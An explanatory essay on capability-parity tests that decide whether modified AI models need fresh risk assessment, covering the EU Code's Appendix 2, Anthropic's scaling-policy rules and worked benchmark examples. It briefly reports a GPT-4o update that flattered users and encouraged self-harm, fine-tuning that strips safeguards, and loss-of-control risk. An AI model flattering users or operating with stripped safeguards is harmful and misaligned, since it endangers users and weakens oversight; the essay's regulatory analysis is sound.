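# Capability-parity tests for releasing modified versions of an AI model

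## What a derived model is and what a release test compares

A capability-parity test compares the abilities of a modified AI model with those of a model that people already know. If the modified model is no more capable, the test either clears it for release or exempts its developer from a full risk assessment. Developers, regulators and the platforms that host model files all have reason to want such a test, because there are far too many modified models to assess each from scratch. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) puts the number of models on one platform, Hugging Face, at over 900,000, many of them apparently versions of earlier ones.

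Changing the weights of a *base model* produces a *derived model*. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what a model has learned. This usage fits the definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), where a model is its trained parameters plus its architecture, and a system is the model plus an interface and other parts. Adding a new prompt or a search tool therefore changes the system but not the model. Such additions can still make the product much better at some tasks, and Williams and colleagues use a wider definition of modification that includes them.

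### How developers turn one model into another

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to make a derived model. The developer trains the model further after its main training run, usually on far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example inputs paired with the desired answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods can update every weight or only a small set of added ones, which costs much less.

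In distillation, a weaker "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs or internal representations of a stronger "teacher". The student before distillation is the base model, because its weights are the ones that change, but the abilities come from the teacher. The distilled model will therefore usually look harmless when compared with the teacher, but much more capable than the original student. Merging has a similar problem because it combines the weights of two or more models, often by some sort of averaging, and so has several bases.

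Other modifications remove something from the model. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen. Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little, and quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, expect all three to lower performance. They did not measure this, but few would dispute it as a rule of thumb. But the loss may not last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

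Fine-tuning and distillation are the modifications that usually raise ability, at least in the area they target. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding a skill is much harder than removing one, but it can still be inexpensive compared with the original training. Williams and colleagues report, from a 2023 survey of techniques for improving finished models, that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and that most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Those figures are old, and some of the techniques were prompting methods that do not change the weights. However, the more recent *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that capability gains increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training.

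Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for bounding in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon. This is why there is interest in testing the derived model itself.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model's *capability* is what it can do when a user or tester gets its best performance. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do in ordinary use. *Safeguards* are the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which AI companies can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, has separate lists for capabilities, such as offensive hacking and long-range planning, and propensities, such as discriminatory bias and a tendency to make up facts. Another list includes how easily someone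 can remove a model's guardrails, what access it has to tools, and how the developer releases it.

A model's capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do) can change independently. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recount that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A comparison of maths and coding scores would probably have missed this change in propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the comparison but leave this for later work.

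A model's safeguards include refusal training, which is part of the weights, and input and output filters, which run outside them. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters, and fine-tuning can erode the refusal training, sometimes by accident. A basic parity test measures only capability, so it doesn't check whether these safeguards still work.

### What a developer gains by reusing an assessment

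Under the EU Code, which contains its own parity test, a full risk assessment requires a company to identify the risks, write scenarios for each, run evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the result is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds protections and repeats the assessment. For a small firm that has spent a few days fine-tuning someone else's model, this could easily cost more than the modification.

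Reusing earlier assessments also has precedent in product safety. Samwald and colleagues say that companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to a model's risks. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, traces the same idea to the European Commission's general guidance on products, under which a manufacturer who modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected. The analogy is weak because those aspects can often be identified in a machine but often not in a neural network, where training on one subject may shift performance on another. CERRE adds that general-purpose AI systems usually lack an initial assessment of the kind that the EU requires for high-risk products, so there may be no assessed baseline to compare with.

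### Distribution, reassessment and responsibility

Rules about modified models settle up to three separate questions, and readers can easily mistake a rule about one for a rule about another.

The bluntest question is whether anyone may distribute the model at all. Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, sort open releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer releases the full weights, provided the risk stays acceptable even for versions whose safeguards others may later remove. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or staggers access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. They give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staggering. Vetted security partners tried the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it released the weights last.

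A modified model may also need a new risk assessment. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected components after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or manner of release. This adds work but does not prohibit release, and the developer may well find that the risk is acceptable.

Legal responsibility is a third matter, separate from the other two, and it depends partly on who changes the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a *downstream modifier* (someone other than the original developer who changes a model) takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, when the modification passes a compute threshold, and the documentation then needs to cover only the modification. The guidelines are not binding law, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able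 to levy fines since August 2026. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to downstream modifiers. When the original developer retrains its own model, the result counts as the same model at a later stage of its life, however heavy the retraining. The same change to the same weights could therefore create a "new model" in law when another company makes it but not when the original developer does, though the original developer may still have to do a fresh assessment.

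Someone who never changed the weights can also be responsible. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added around the model had led it to produce the material.

Some rules do tie these matters together. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, a single finding of "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment but does not ban the system. If an outsider made the change, the same finding also makes them the legally responsible provider.

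### Hosted models and open weights

OpenAI dealt with the flattering version of GPT-4o by going back to the previous one, which it could do because GPT-4o ran on servers the company controlled. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an *open-weight model* (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify). Casper and colleagues counted over three million downloads of that model a month. A developer can still release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. If a release test wrongly passes an open-weight model, the mistake is therefore permanent, whereas the developer of a hosted model can correct it if someone notices in time.

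A derived model can add risk even if it is no more capable than a base model whose weights are already public. Its *marginal risk* is the risk its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues accept that this risk is small for an open model that only reproduces cheap and widely available abilities. But they also point out that most people lack the skill to strip a large model of its safeguards, so when a professional team does it and publishes the result, people who could not have made the change themselves can download it.

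The comparison is weaker still when the base model is hosted and the derived model is open. The two may have identical scores, but the hosted model had filters and account monitoring that are not included with the open weights. Tse and colleagues therefore treat a change in how a model is released as a reason to re-test, and would judge open weights by what a well-resourced group could achieve by fine-tuning them rather than by how the model behaves on the day of publication.

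### The general form of a parity test

In every parity test based on scores, testers run the derived model and a *reference model* on a list of benchmarks. The reference model may be the base or another model that has already been assessed or is already available. Choosing the base supports the claim that the modification made nothing worse, while choosing the best model already on the market supports the claim that the release gives the public nothing new.

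The reference model scores *r*ᵢ on benchmark *i*, and the derived model scores *m*ᵢ. The gain on that benchmark is *g*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ. The rule combines the gains into one number and compares it with a *margin*, the largest gain that counts as no gain. Some margin is necessary because the same model scores slightly differently from one run to the next. The last part of the rule is the consequence, which can make one rule mild and another severe even if their arithmetic is identical. Passing may permit release or only exempt the model from a full assessment, and failing may prohibit release or only require that assessment.

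The families of rules differ mostly in how they combine the gains. A *strict test* uses the largest gain on any benchmark, so a model fails if even one score rises by more than measurement error. An *aggregate test* combines many scores into one measure, such as an average, so some scores can rise without the model failing. A *category test* uses only the scores from chosen domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. A *compute proxy* uses the amount of computation that went into the modification instead of scores.

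All the score-based versions depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. If they work for weeks on the reference model and for an afternoon on the derived one, the derived model will look weaker than it is.

The table shows an example with one base model and four models derived from it. The base model is also the reference. The numbers are invented, and scores run from 0 to 100. The example assumes that the base model answered every test question without refusing, so removing its safeguards does not by itself raise a score.

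| Model | General knowledge | Maths | Coding | Long documents | Biology troubleshooting | Cyber exercises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| A: customer-service version | 79 | 60 | 50 | 71 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| B: cyber specialist | 74 | 57 | 50 | 67 | 38 | 42 | 54.7 |
| C: maths tutor | 80 | 72 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 57 |
| D: safeguards removed | 79 | 60 | 49 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 54.7 |

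Model B's result depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Its average is 0.3 points below the base model's, but its largest single gain is 12 points. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead measure how much a model has changed, whether or not it has improved, using a distance between the two lists of scores that counts losses as much as gains. One version takes the largest single change in either direction, which for B is again 12 points. The version they prefer adds up all the changes regardless of sign, partly because successive modifications that push in the same direction then add up as well. For B the total is 26 points, more than half of it from losses. They leave it to policymakers to decide how large a distance should count as a new model.

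## The case for allowing no benchmark gain

Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, which Samwald and colleagues completed in July 2025, is the clearest published example of a strict test, under which no single score may rise beyond measurement error. If a model passes, its developer may treat it as "similarly safe or safer" compared with the reference model and skip some of the work the Code otherwise requires.

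Few companies have to do that work. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, and the Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafting chairs wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. If so, a shortcut for the less worrying models would matter much more.

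A company applies Appendix 2 separately to each risk. It must consider any risks it identifies and always these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. A model can therefore pass on biological weapons but fail on cyberattack.

### Choosing a safe reference model

A model can serve as a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

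1. It was on the market before the chapter came out. Alternatively, its developer has completed the Code's full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and "affordances", such as its access to tools.
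3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The allowance for older models means that a reference model may never have been assessed under the Code. This gap closes over time, because a new flagship model will outscore any early-2025 model on almost every benchmark and so fail the comparison.

The requirement to know the reference model well is harder for outsiders to meet. The Code presumes a company knows enough if it built the reference model or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but often little else. There may also be no report to rely on. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, noted that Meta had not signed the Code. On a literal reading, a newer model from a company that hasn't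 signed the Code can't be a safe reference model unless that company has gone through the Code's process anyway.

The test is therefore easiest for a company comparing two of its own models. Campos gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The developer would put most of its effort into showing that Opus, the strongest, is safe, and then apply similar protections to the other two.

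### What the derived model has to show

The derived model must also meet three conditions, which concern risk scenarios, scores and known differences.

The company works through the scenarios in which the model could contribute to the harm in question. The model passes only if the company foresees no scenario materially different from those for the reference model.

The company runs both models on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks that are at least state of the art. On every benchmark, the modified model must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". In the notation introduced earlier, *g*ᵢ ≤ *ε* for every benchmark *i*, where *ε* is the margin. The Code gives no value for *ε*, but it lets the company disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in the risk. The benchmarks must meet the Code's ordinary standards for evaluations,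 which include enough elicitation to match what the relevant kind of attacker could manage.

The company must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen. Appendix 2 therefore requires much more than a benchmark comparison. A developer that knows its fine-tuning removed the model's refusals can't pass just because its benchmark scores haven't risen.

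The company must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, for instance about measurement errors or a reference model it doesn't know well. The safety margin makes the test stricter, because noise can hide a real rise behind an observed tie, whereas the margin of error *ε* loosens the test by allowing a small observed rise that may be noise. Samwald and colleagues do not explain how to combine the two, and the choice makes a large difference when benchmarks are short.

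A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence gives reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The company then has six months to find another safe reference model or complete everything it skipped. This clause does not require the company to withdraw the derived model during those months. If the new evidence shows that the derived model's risks are unacceptable, the Code's general rule on unacceptable risk also applies.

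### What a passing model is spared

Passing removes the following duties, and no others:

- **Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5).** The company need not have independent experts evaluate the model for the risk in question.
- **Outside access after release (part of Measure 3.5).** It need not give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
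- **Six-monthly report updates (part of Measure 7.6).** These normally apply to a company's most capable models. The company escapes them only if the model passes for every risk it has identified.
- **Published summaries (part of Measure 10.2).** It need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If all its models pass, it need not publish a summary of its general safety framework either.

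The company still has to identify and analyse the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and monitor the model after release. It also has to send a report to the AI Office, in which it must now justify the choice of reference model, the finding of similar safety and the lack of outside evaluators. Campos expects "very few specific things to do" for the smaller models in his example, which seems an underestimate given these duties. He may be relying on the Code's general permission not to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, which could save a company further work.

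A model that fails Appendix 2 is not banned, but it must go through a full assessment with none of these exemptions. Outside evaluation is normally required, but a company that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator may continue without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Measure 4.2 can stop a release, because it allows a company to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections and assess it again. This applies even if the model passed the parity test, since such a model can still have unacceptable risks. A developer can sell a model that failed the test as soon as it has completed the assessment and found the risks acceptable.

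The Code contains another capability comparison, separate from the one in Appendix 2. A company need not protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. The reasoning is that theft would add little risk, because a thief would gain little that they could not download.

### From the third draft to the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, contained two parity tests. Measure II.4.2 covered "safely derived models", and Measure II.11.1 covered models "similarly safe" to another. The final text merged the two tests.

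| | Draft II.4.2: safely derived | Draft II.11.1: similarly safe | Final Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to reference model | Made directly from it | Any | Any |
| Benchmarks | General capabilities | Relevant capabilities and identified risks | "Relevant" light-weight benchmarks |
| Allowed rise | Negligible margin of error | None stated | Negligible margin of error, plus minor increases without material added risk |
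| Main savings | Reuse of the reference model's risk analysis; no outside evaluation | No outside evaluation | No outside evaluation; lighter monitoring, updates and publication |

The draft's test for safely derived models was stricter than its other test in most respects. It required that benchmark scores not rise and that the developer had made no change intended or likely to raise general capabilities. A fine-tune meant to make the model generally more capable would have failed even if it hadn't worked. The drafters said they wanted to avoid needless duplication but feared that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and they asked for criticism.

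In its *EU AI Act* comments on the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the avoidance of duplicated effort on derived models. The evaluation organisation METR wrote a sample safety policy for developers to adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. It lets a company omit "some or all" of its processes after minor modifications, provided the reasons for accepting the original model's risk clearly still apply to the modified model.

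The final test is easier to pass than the draft's test for safely derived models. The derived model no longer has to come from the reference model, minor increases may not count, and the word "material" now qualifies both the scenarios and the known differences. But passing also gives a company less. Under the draft, a company could use the reference model's evaluation results instead of running the same evaluations again, and Appendix 2 contains no such permission. The final version also added the safety margin and the six-month rule. The drafters therefore widened the definition they had worried about but reduced what a company could gain by exploiting it.

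### Legal standing and use by late 2026

The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. Companies sign because, according to the European Commission, signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in some other way. Campos listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories in August 2025. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the European Commission will invite signatories to sign any new version, so a revised Appendix 2 would not bind them automatically.

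No company appears to have publicly relied on Appendix 2 by late 2026. The signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE, a digital-policy project, has reported on two of the taskforce's meetings, and neither report mentions Appendix 2. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) says the July 2026 meeting covered monitoring after release, competition between developers and copyright. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the previous meeting.

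This is weak evidence that nobody uses it. A company justifies its use of the test in a report to the AI Office, but if it passes, it does not have to publish a summary of that report, so several companies could be using the test without anyone outside knowing. METR (2025) evidently expected some interest, since its updated sample policy for the final Code has a section on similarly safe or safer models.

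### Why allow no gain at all

The main attraction of a strict test is that it requires few assumptions. Suppose the reference model's risks are acceptable. If the derived model is no better at anything, it should not enable any harm that the reference model could not already help with. This leaves aside changes in safeguards and propensities, and the benchmarks must cover the abilities that matter, but nobody has to judge which abilities those are.

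That is an advantage because such opinions have a poor record. Campos gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from material in the prompt. Early language models could not do this, nobody predicted that later ones would, and the ability gave people more ways to misuse them. A list of dangerous skills written before then would have left it out. A strict test with a broad set of benchmarks would have had a fair chance of detecting the change, since a model that learns from its prompt does better on many ordinary tasks. Ordinary skills can also serve dangerous ends, as when the ability to follow a long document, useful in any office, is used to find weaknesses in a large body of code.

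A strict test also permits no trade-offs between benchmarks. Model B's losses in general knowledge and maths pull its average below the base model's, but they don't reduce the harm to the victim of a cyberattack, and they don't help B pass a strict test.

A little algebra shows how much a pass supports. If *g*ᵢ ≤ *ε* on every benchmark, then for any weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1,

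∑ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ ≤ *ε*.

A model that passes the strict test therefore also passes every weighted-average test with the same benchmarks and margin, whatever the weights. People who disagree about whether biology should count twice as much as coding can all accept the result. The model also passes any category test that applies the same margin to some of those benchmarks. Passing one of these other tests does not guarantee passing the strict test, as model B shows.

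The rule is also easy to state and check. An auditor needs only two sets of scores and a margin, with no formula to dispute. Anyone who can reproduce a single gain above the margin has shown that the model fails, unless some exception applies. Adding benchmarks can't lower the largest gain, so a developer can't hide a jump in hacking ability by adding trivia quizzes, as it could if the rule used a simple average. The developer could still leave out a benchmark that shows a large gain, so someone has to control the list.

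### The objection from useful models

People usually modify a model to make it better at something. Model C, the maths tutor, gained 12 points in maths and nothing anywhere else, so it fails the test. Most fine-tuned and distilled models that work as intended will also fail, at least when the reference is the model they started from. The models that pass will mostly be compressed versions, smaller siblings, versions with extra safeguards, and fine-tunes that change only tone or format.

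If C fails the test, it loses only a shortcut, since under the EU Code its developer can still release it after a full assessment. The developer would also need to arrange outside evaluation, give evaluators access after release, provide more frequent updates if C is among the company's most capable models, and perhaps publish a summary. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations and gives the same period as an example for a public call for evaluators, so the delay might be a month or two. For a company that trains frontier models, this is a manageable nuisance. Wrongly passing a model is worse than losing some money and time, because the model may be released without any independent expert having looked at it.

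This reply is convincing for the EU Code, but only because the consequence of failing is mild. A platform that used the same arithmetic to decide which models to host would reject C for being good at maths, which would be very hard to defend.

Even if that reply is right, a strict test may also defeat the purpose of parity testing, which is to save expert time for the models that need it. If nearly every worthwhile modification fails, evaluators will spend much of their time on models such as maths tutors. A strict test is a good way to identify some models that need less scrutiny, but it barely helps evaluators tell which of the others are dangerous.

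### How strict is the final text?

The exception for minor increases reduces this problem but makes the rule somewhat more complicated. The increase has to be minor and cause no material increase in the risk. Samwald and colleagues define neither "minor" nor "material". A rise of 12 points from a base of 60 would be difficult to call minor, so the exception doesn't help C. A rise of 3 points could probably qualify.

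To use the exception, however, a company has to judge how a skill relates to a harm. When considering biological weapons, it might reasonably disregard a 3-point gain in maths, but not one in troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The strict test was supposed to make this judgement unnecessary, and the exception brings it back for small gains. The company makes the judgement first, and small gains could add up over several releases. The company is somewhat constrained because it must justify its use of the test to the AI Office, and because every measure in the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

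The word "relevant" could loosen the test further. The draft rule for safely derived models used benchmarks of general capabilities, while Appendix 2 uses relevant ones. The clause in Appendix 2 applies to one risk at a time, so the natural reading is that the benchmarks must be relevant to that risk. On this reading, a maths score might not count in the comparison for biological weapons, and C could pass for that risk despite its 12 points. Appendix 2 would then be close to a category test with a strict comparison inside each category.

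A broader reading is also possible because general ability contributes to most of the listed risks. Loss of control, for instance, includes models that improve other AI systems, and mathematical skill plausibly helps with that. The AI Office may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts, and this one would be worth clarifying.

### The verdicts on models A to D

The table shows the results of the strict test for the four invented models, first with no margin and then with an invented margin of 2 points. The last column gives the likely result under Appendix 2 as a whole, assuming the base model qualifies as a safe reference model and the descriptions mention every important change.

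| Model | Largest gain | Scores only, no margin | Scores only, 2-point margin | Appendix 2 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: customer-service version | +1, long documents | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B: cyber specialist | +12, cyber exercises | Fail | Fail | Fail for cyberattack; may pass for biological weapons |
| C: maths tutor | +12, maths | Fail | Fail | Depends on whether maths is relevant to the risk |
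| D: safeguards removed | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail, because of a known loss of safeguards |

Without a margin, model A fails because of a one-point gain on long documents, which might well disappear if the testers reran the benchmark.

Model B fails on scores with either margin, as it should. Under Appendix 2, it could fail for cyberattack but pass for biological weapons, because its biology score fell by 2 points. Its developer would then need outside evaluators for cyberattack but not for biological weapons. The six-monthly updates would still apply if B were capable enough, because the exemption requires a pass for every risk.

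Model D is the only one of the four whose makers deliberately removed protections. It is also the only one whose scores pass even when no benchmark gain is allowed, because it is no better than the base model at anything. The condition on known differences in Appendix 2 rules it out, but only if the developer knows that the safeguards are gone and is willing to admit it.

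## The case for judging overall capability

Model C, the maths tutor, can pass an aggregate test despite its gain in maths. Supporters of such tests hold that a modified model needs a new assessment only if it is notably more capable overall. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used two such rules to decide which of its own new versions need one.

### The fourfold rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

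1. The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, by the equivalent of at least four times as much "effective compute".
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

The staff member in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, a model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

Effective compute expresses an improvement in scores as an increase in training compute. Developers know roughly how scores rise with training compute, so they can estimate how much more would have produced a given improvement. Anthropic defines a *K*-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would have come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by *K*. Better algorithms can therefore increase effective compute, as can larger training runs.

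Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to the combined score. A gain of *g* points then corresponds to

*K* = 10^(*g*/10),

and the fourfold limit is a gain of about 6 points. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points, the limit would be about 3 points. The margin is therefore narrower on tests where progress is hard, which seems sensible.

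This rule is a hybrid. It combines results as an aggregate test does, but Anthropic took the tests from risky domains, as in a category test. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its "capability thresholds", the levels of ability at which it required stronger safeguards. It gave coding and science as examples of what the datasets would cover. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon.

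Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and elicitation. This is a serious weakness in applying the rule to derived models, because most of them come from fine-tuning. Six months of light adjustments counted the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic also called effective compute an open research question and said it might replace that measure.

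The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Its experience is some evidence that requiring full assessments too often can make each one worse.

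One strength of Anthropic's rule was that it compared each update with the last fully assessed model. Suppose each update has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If the company compared every update only with its immediate predecessor, none would come near the fourfold limit. But the fourth update would have about five times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so Anthropic's rule would trigger an assessment.

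Failing this test led to a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month, but did not stop the release. Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards only if it could not show that the model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not strengthen them, it would restrict deployment.

The same policy used effective compute in a much harsher rule, which allowed no margin and could require a pause in training. If a model needed security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would not train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute.

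### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied the fourfold rule to Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4 that it released in August 2025. It had published its full assessment of Opus 4 in May. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the new version met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic still ran some automated tests, but no trials with human participants and no sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It also did not ask its government partners to test the model before release.

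The table shows some of the results. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved, of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Hard software problems solved, of 42 (average) | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| Writing a compiler, advanced tests | 9.4% | 6.8% |
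| Text-based reinforcement learning task | 0.625 | 0.425 |

Opus 4.1 would almost certainly have failed a strict test, since few people would call a ten-point gain on the basic compiler tests negligible. But Anthropic's verdict looks right, because most of the gains are small, several scores fell, and nothing in the table suggests that the model needed weeks of expert attention.

It is hard to check, however, because the addendum gives no figure for effective compute. A reader cannot tell whether the improvement was equivalent to 1.2 times the compute or 3.9 times. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* product page also makes the update sound larger. There, the coding company Windsurf reports a gain of one standard deviation on its benchmark for junior developers, roughly the same leap as from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Windsurf's benchmark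 measures one kind of work and was not part of Anthropic's risk tests. But the difference shows how much "notably more capable" depends on which tests are counted.

### A rule without a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) drops the fourfold and six-month limits. The company must now publish a new risk analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are from chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The policy does not quantify "significantly". Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a page last updated on 2 December 2026.

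Anthropic's decision to stop using a number is understandable, because the company had never had a settled way to measure effective compute. But without a number, an outsider can no longer show that Anthropic has broken the rule, except in a flagrant case.

But passing now spares Anthropic less work than it did under version 2.2, when a model that passed needed no further testing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months that must cover every publicly released model. A model that passes therefore avoids only a separate analysis before the next report. Anthropic may analyse similar models together in a Risk Report if it justifies the grouping. A vague trigger is less worrying under this version because the next full report is at most six months away.

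Anthropic made this kind of judgement when it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) concluded that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed but not put on general release. Part of the evidence was a composite index, on which Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between its predecessor Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3). Anthropic based these scores on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

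Opus 4.8 did beat Mythos Preview on two of the automated biology tests, and Anthropic explained why it discounted each result:

- **Evading DNA screening.** Opus 4.8 got past the screening for seven out of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that its grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.
- **Ranking RNA sequences.** Opus 4.8 was better at ranking sequences overall. Anthropic added an analysis of only the sequences with the highest predicted scores, because those are the ones that a laboratory would actually develop, and there Opus 4.8 was significantly worse.

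Both explanations are plausible, but each also removed an obstacle to the conclusion that the rest of the evidence favoured. Readers have to trust that Anthropic would have looked as hard for errors in a reassuring result. A strict test would have left less room for uneven scrutiny.

The choice of reference mattered even more. Opus 4.7 was the strongest Claude model on general release before Opus 4.8, and the index rose by only 1.4 points between them. In one test, each model tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 succeeded fully in 1.2% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. This jump matters a great deal when Opus 4.8 is compared with what the public could already use, but not when it is compared with Mythos Preview, the most capable model Anthropic had analysed, which was generally much stronger at hacking than either. Anthropic relied on its safeguards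 to close the gap between the two public models, and with them on, the two had generally comparable cyber abilities. Because Opus 4.8, unlike Mythos Preview, was going on general release, Anthropic also analysed two further ways it could cause harm.

### How a composite index weights its parts

Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the original index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale without taking a simple average or assigning weights by hand.

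The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who have sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model with a capability *C*ₘ for each AI model *m* and a difficulty *D*_b for each benchmark *b*. Each benchmark also has a slope *α*_b, which expresses how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the usual formula with these parameters, the expected score is

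1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Nearly every model far above that level scores close to 100%, and nearly every model far below it scores close to zero, so a benchmark is most informative about models whose capability is near its difficulty.

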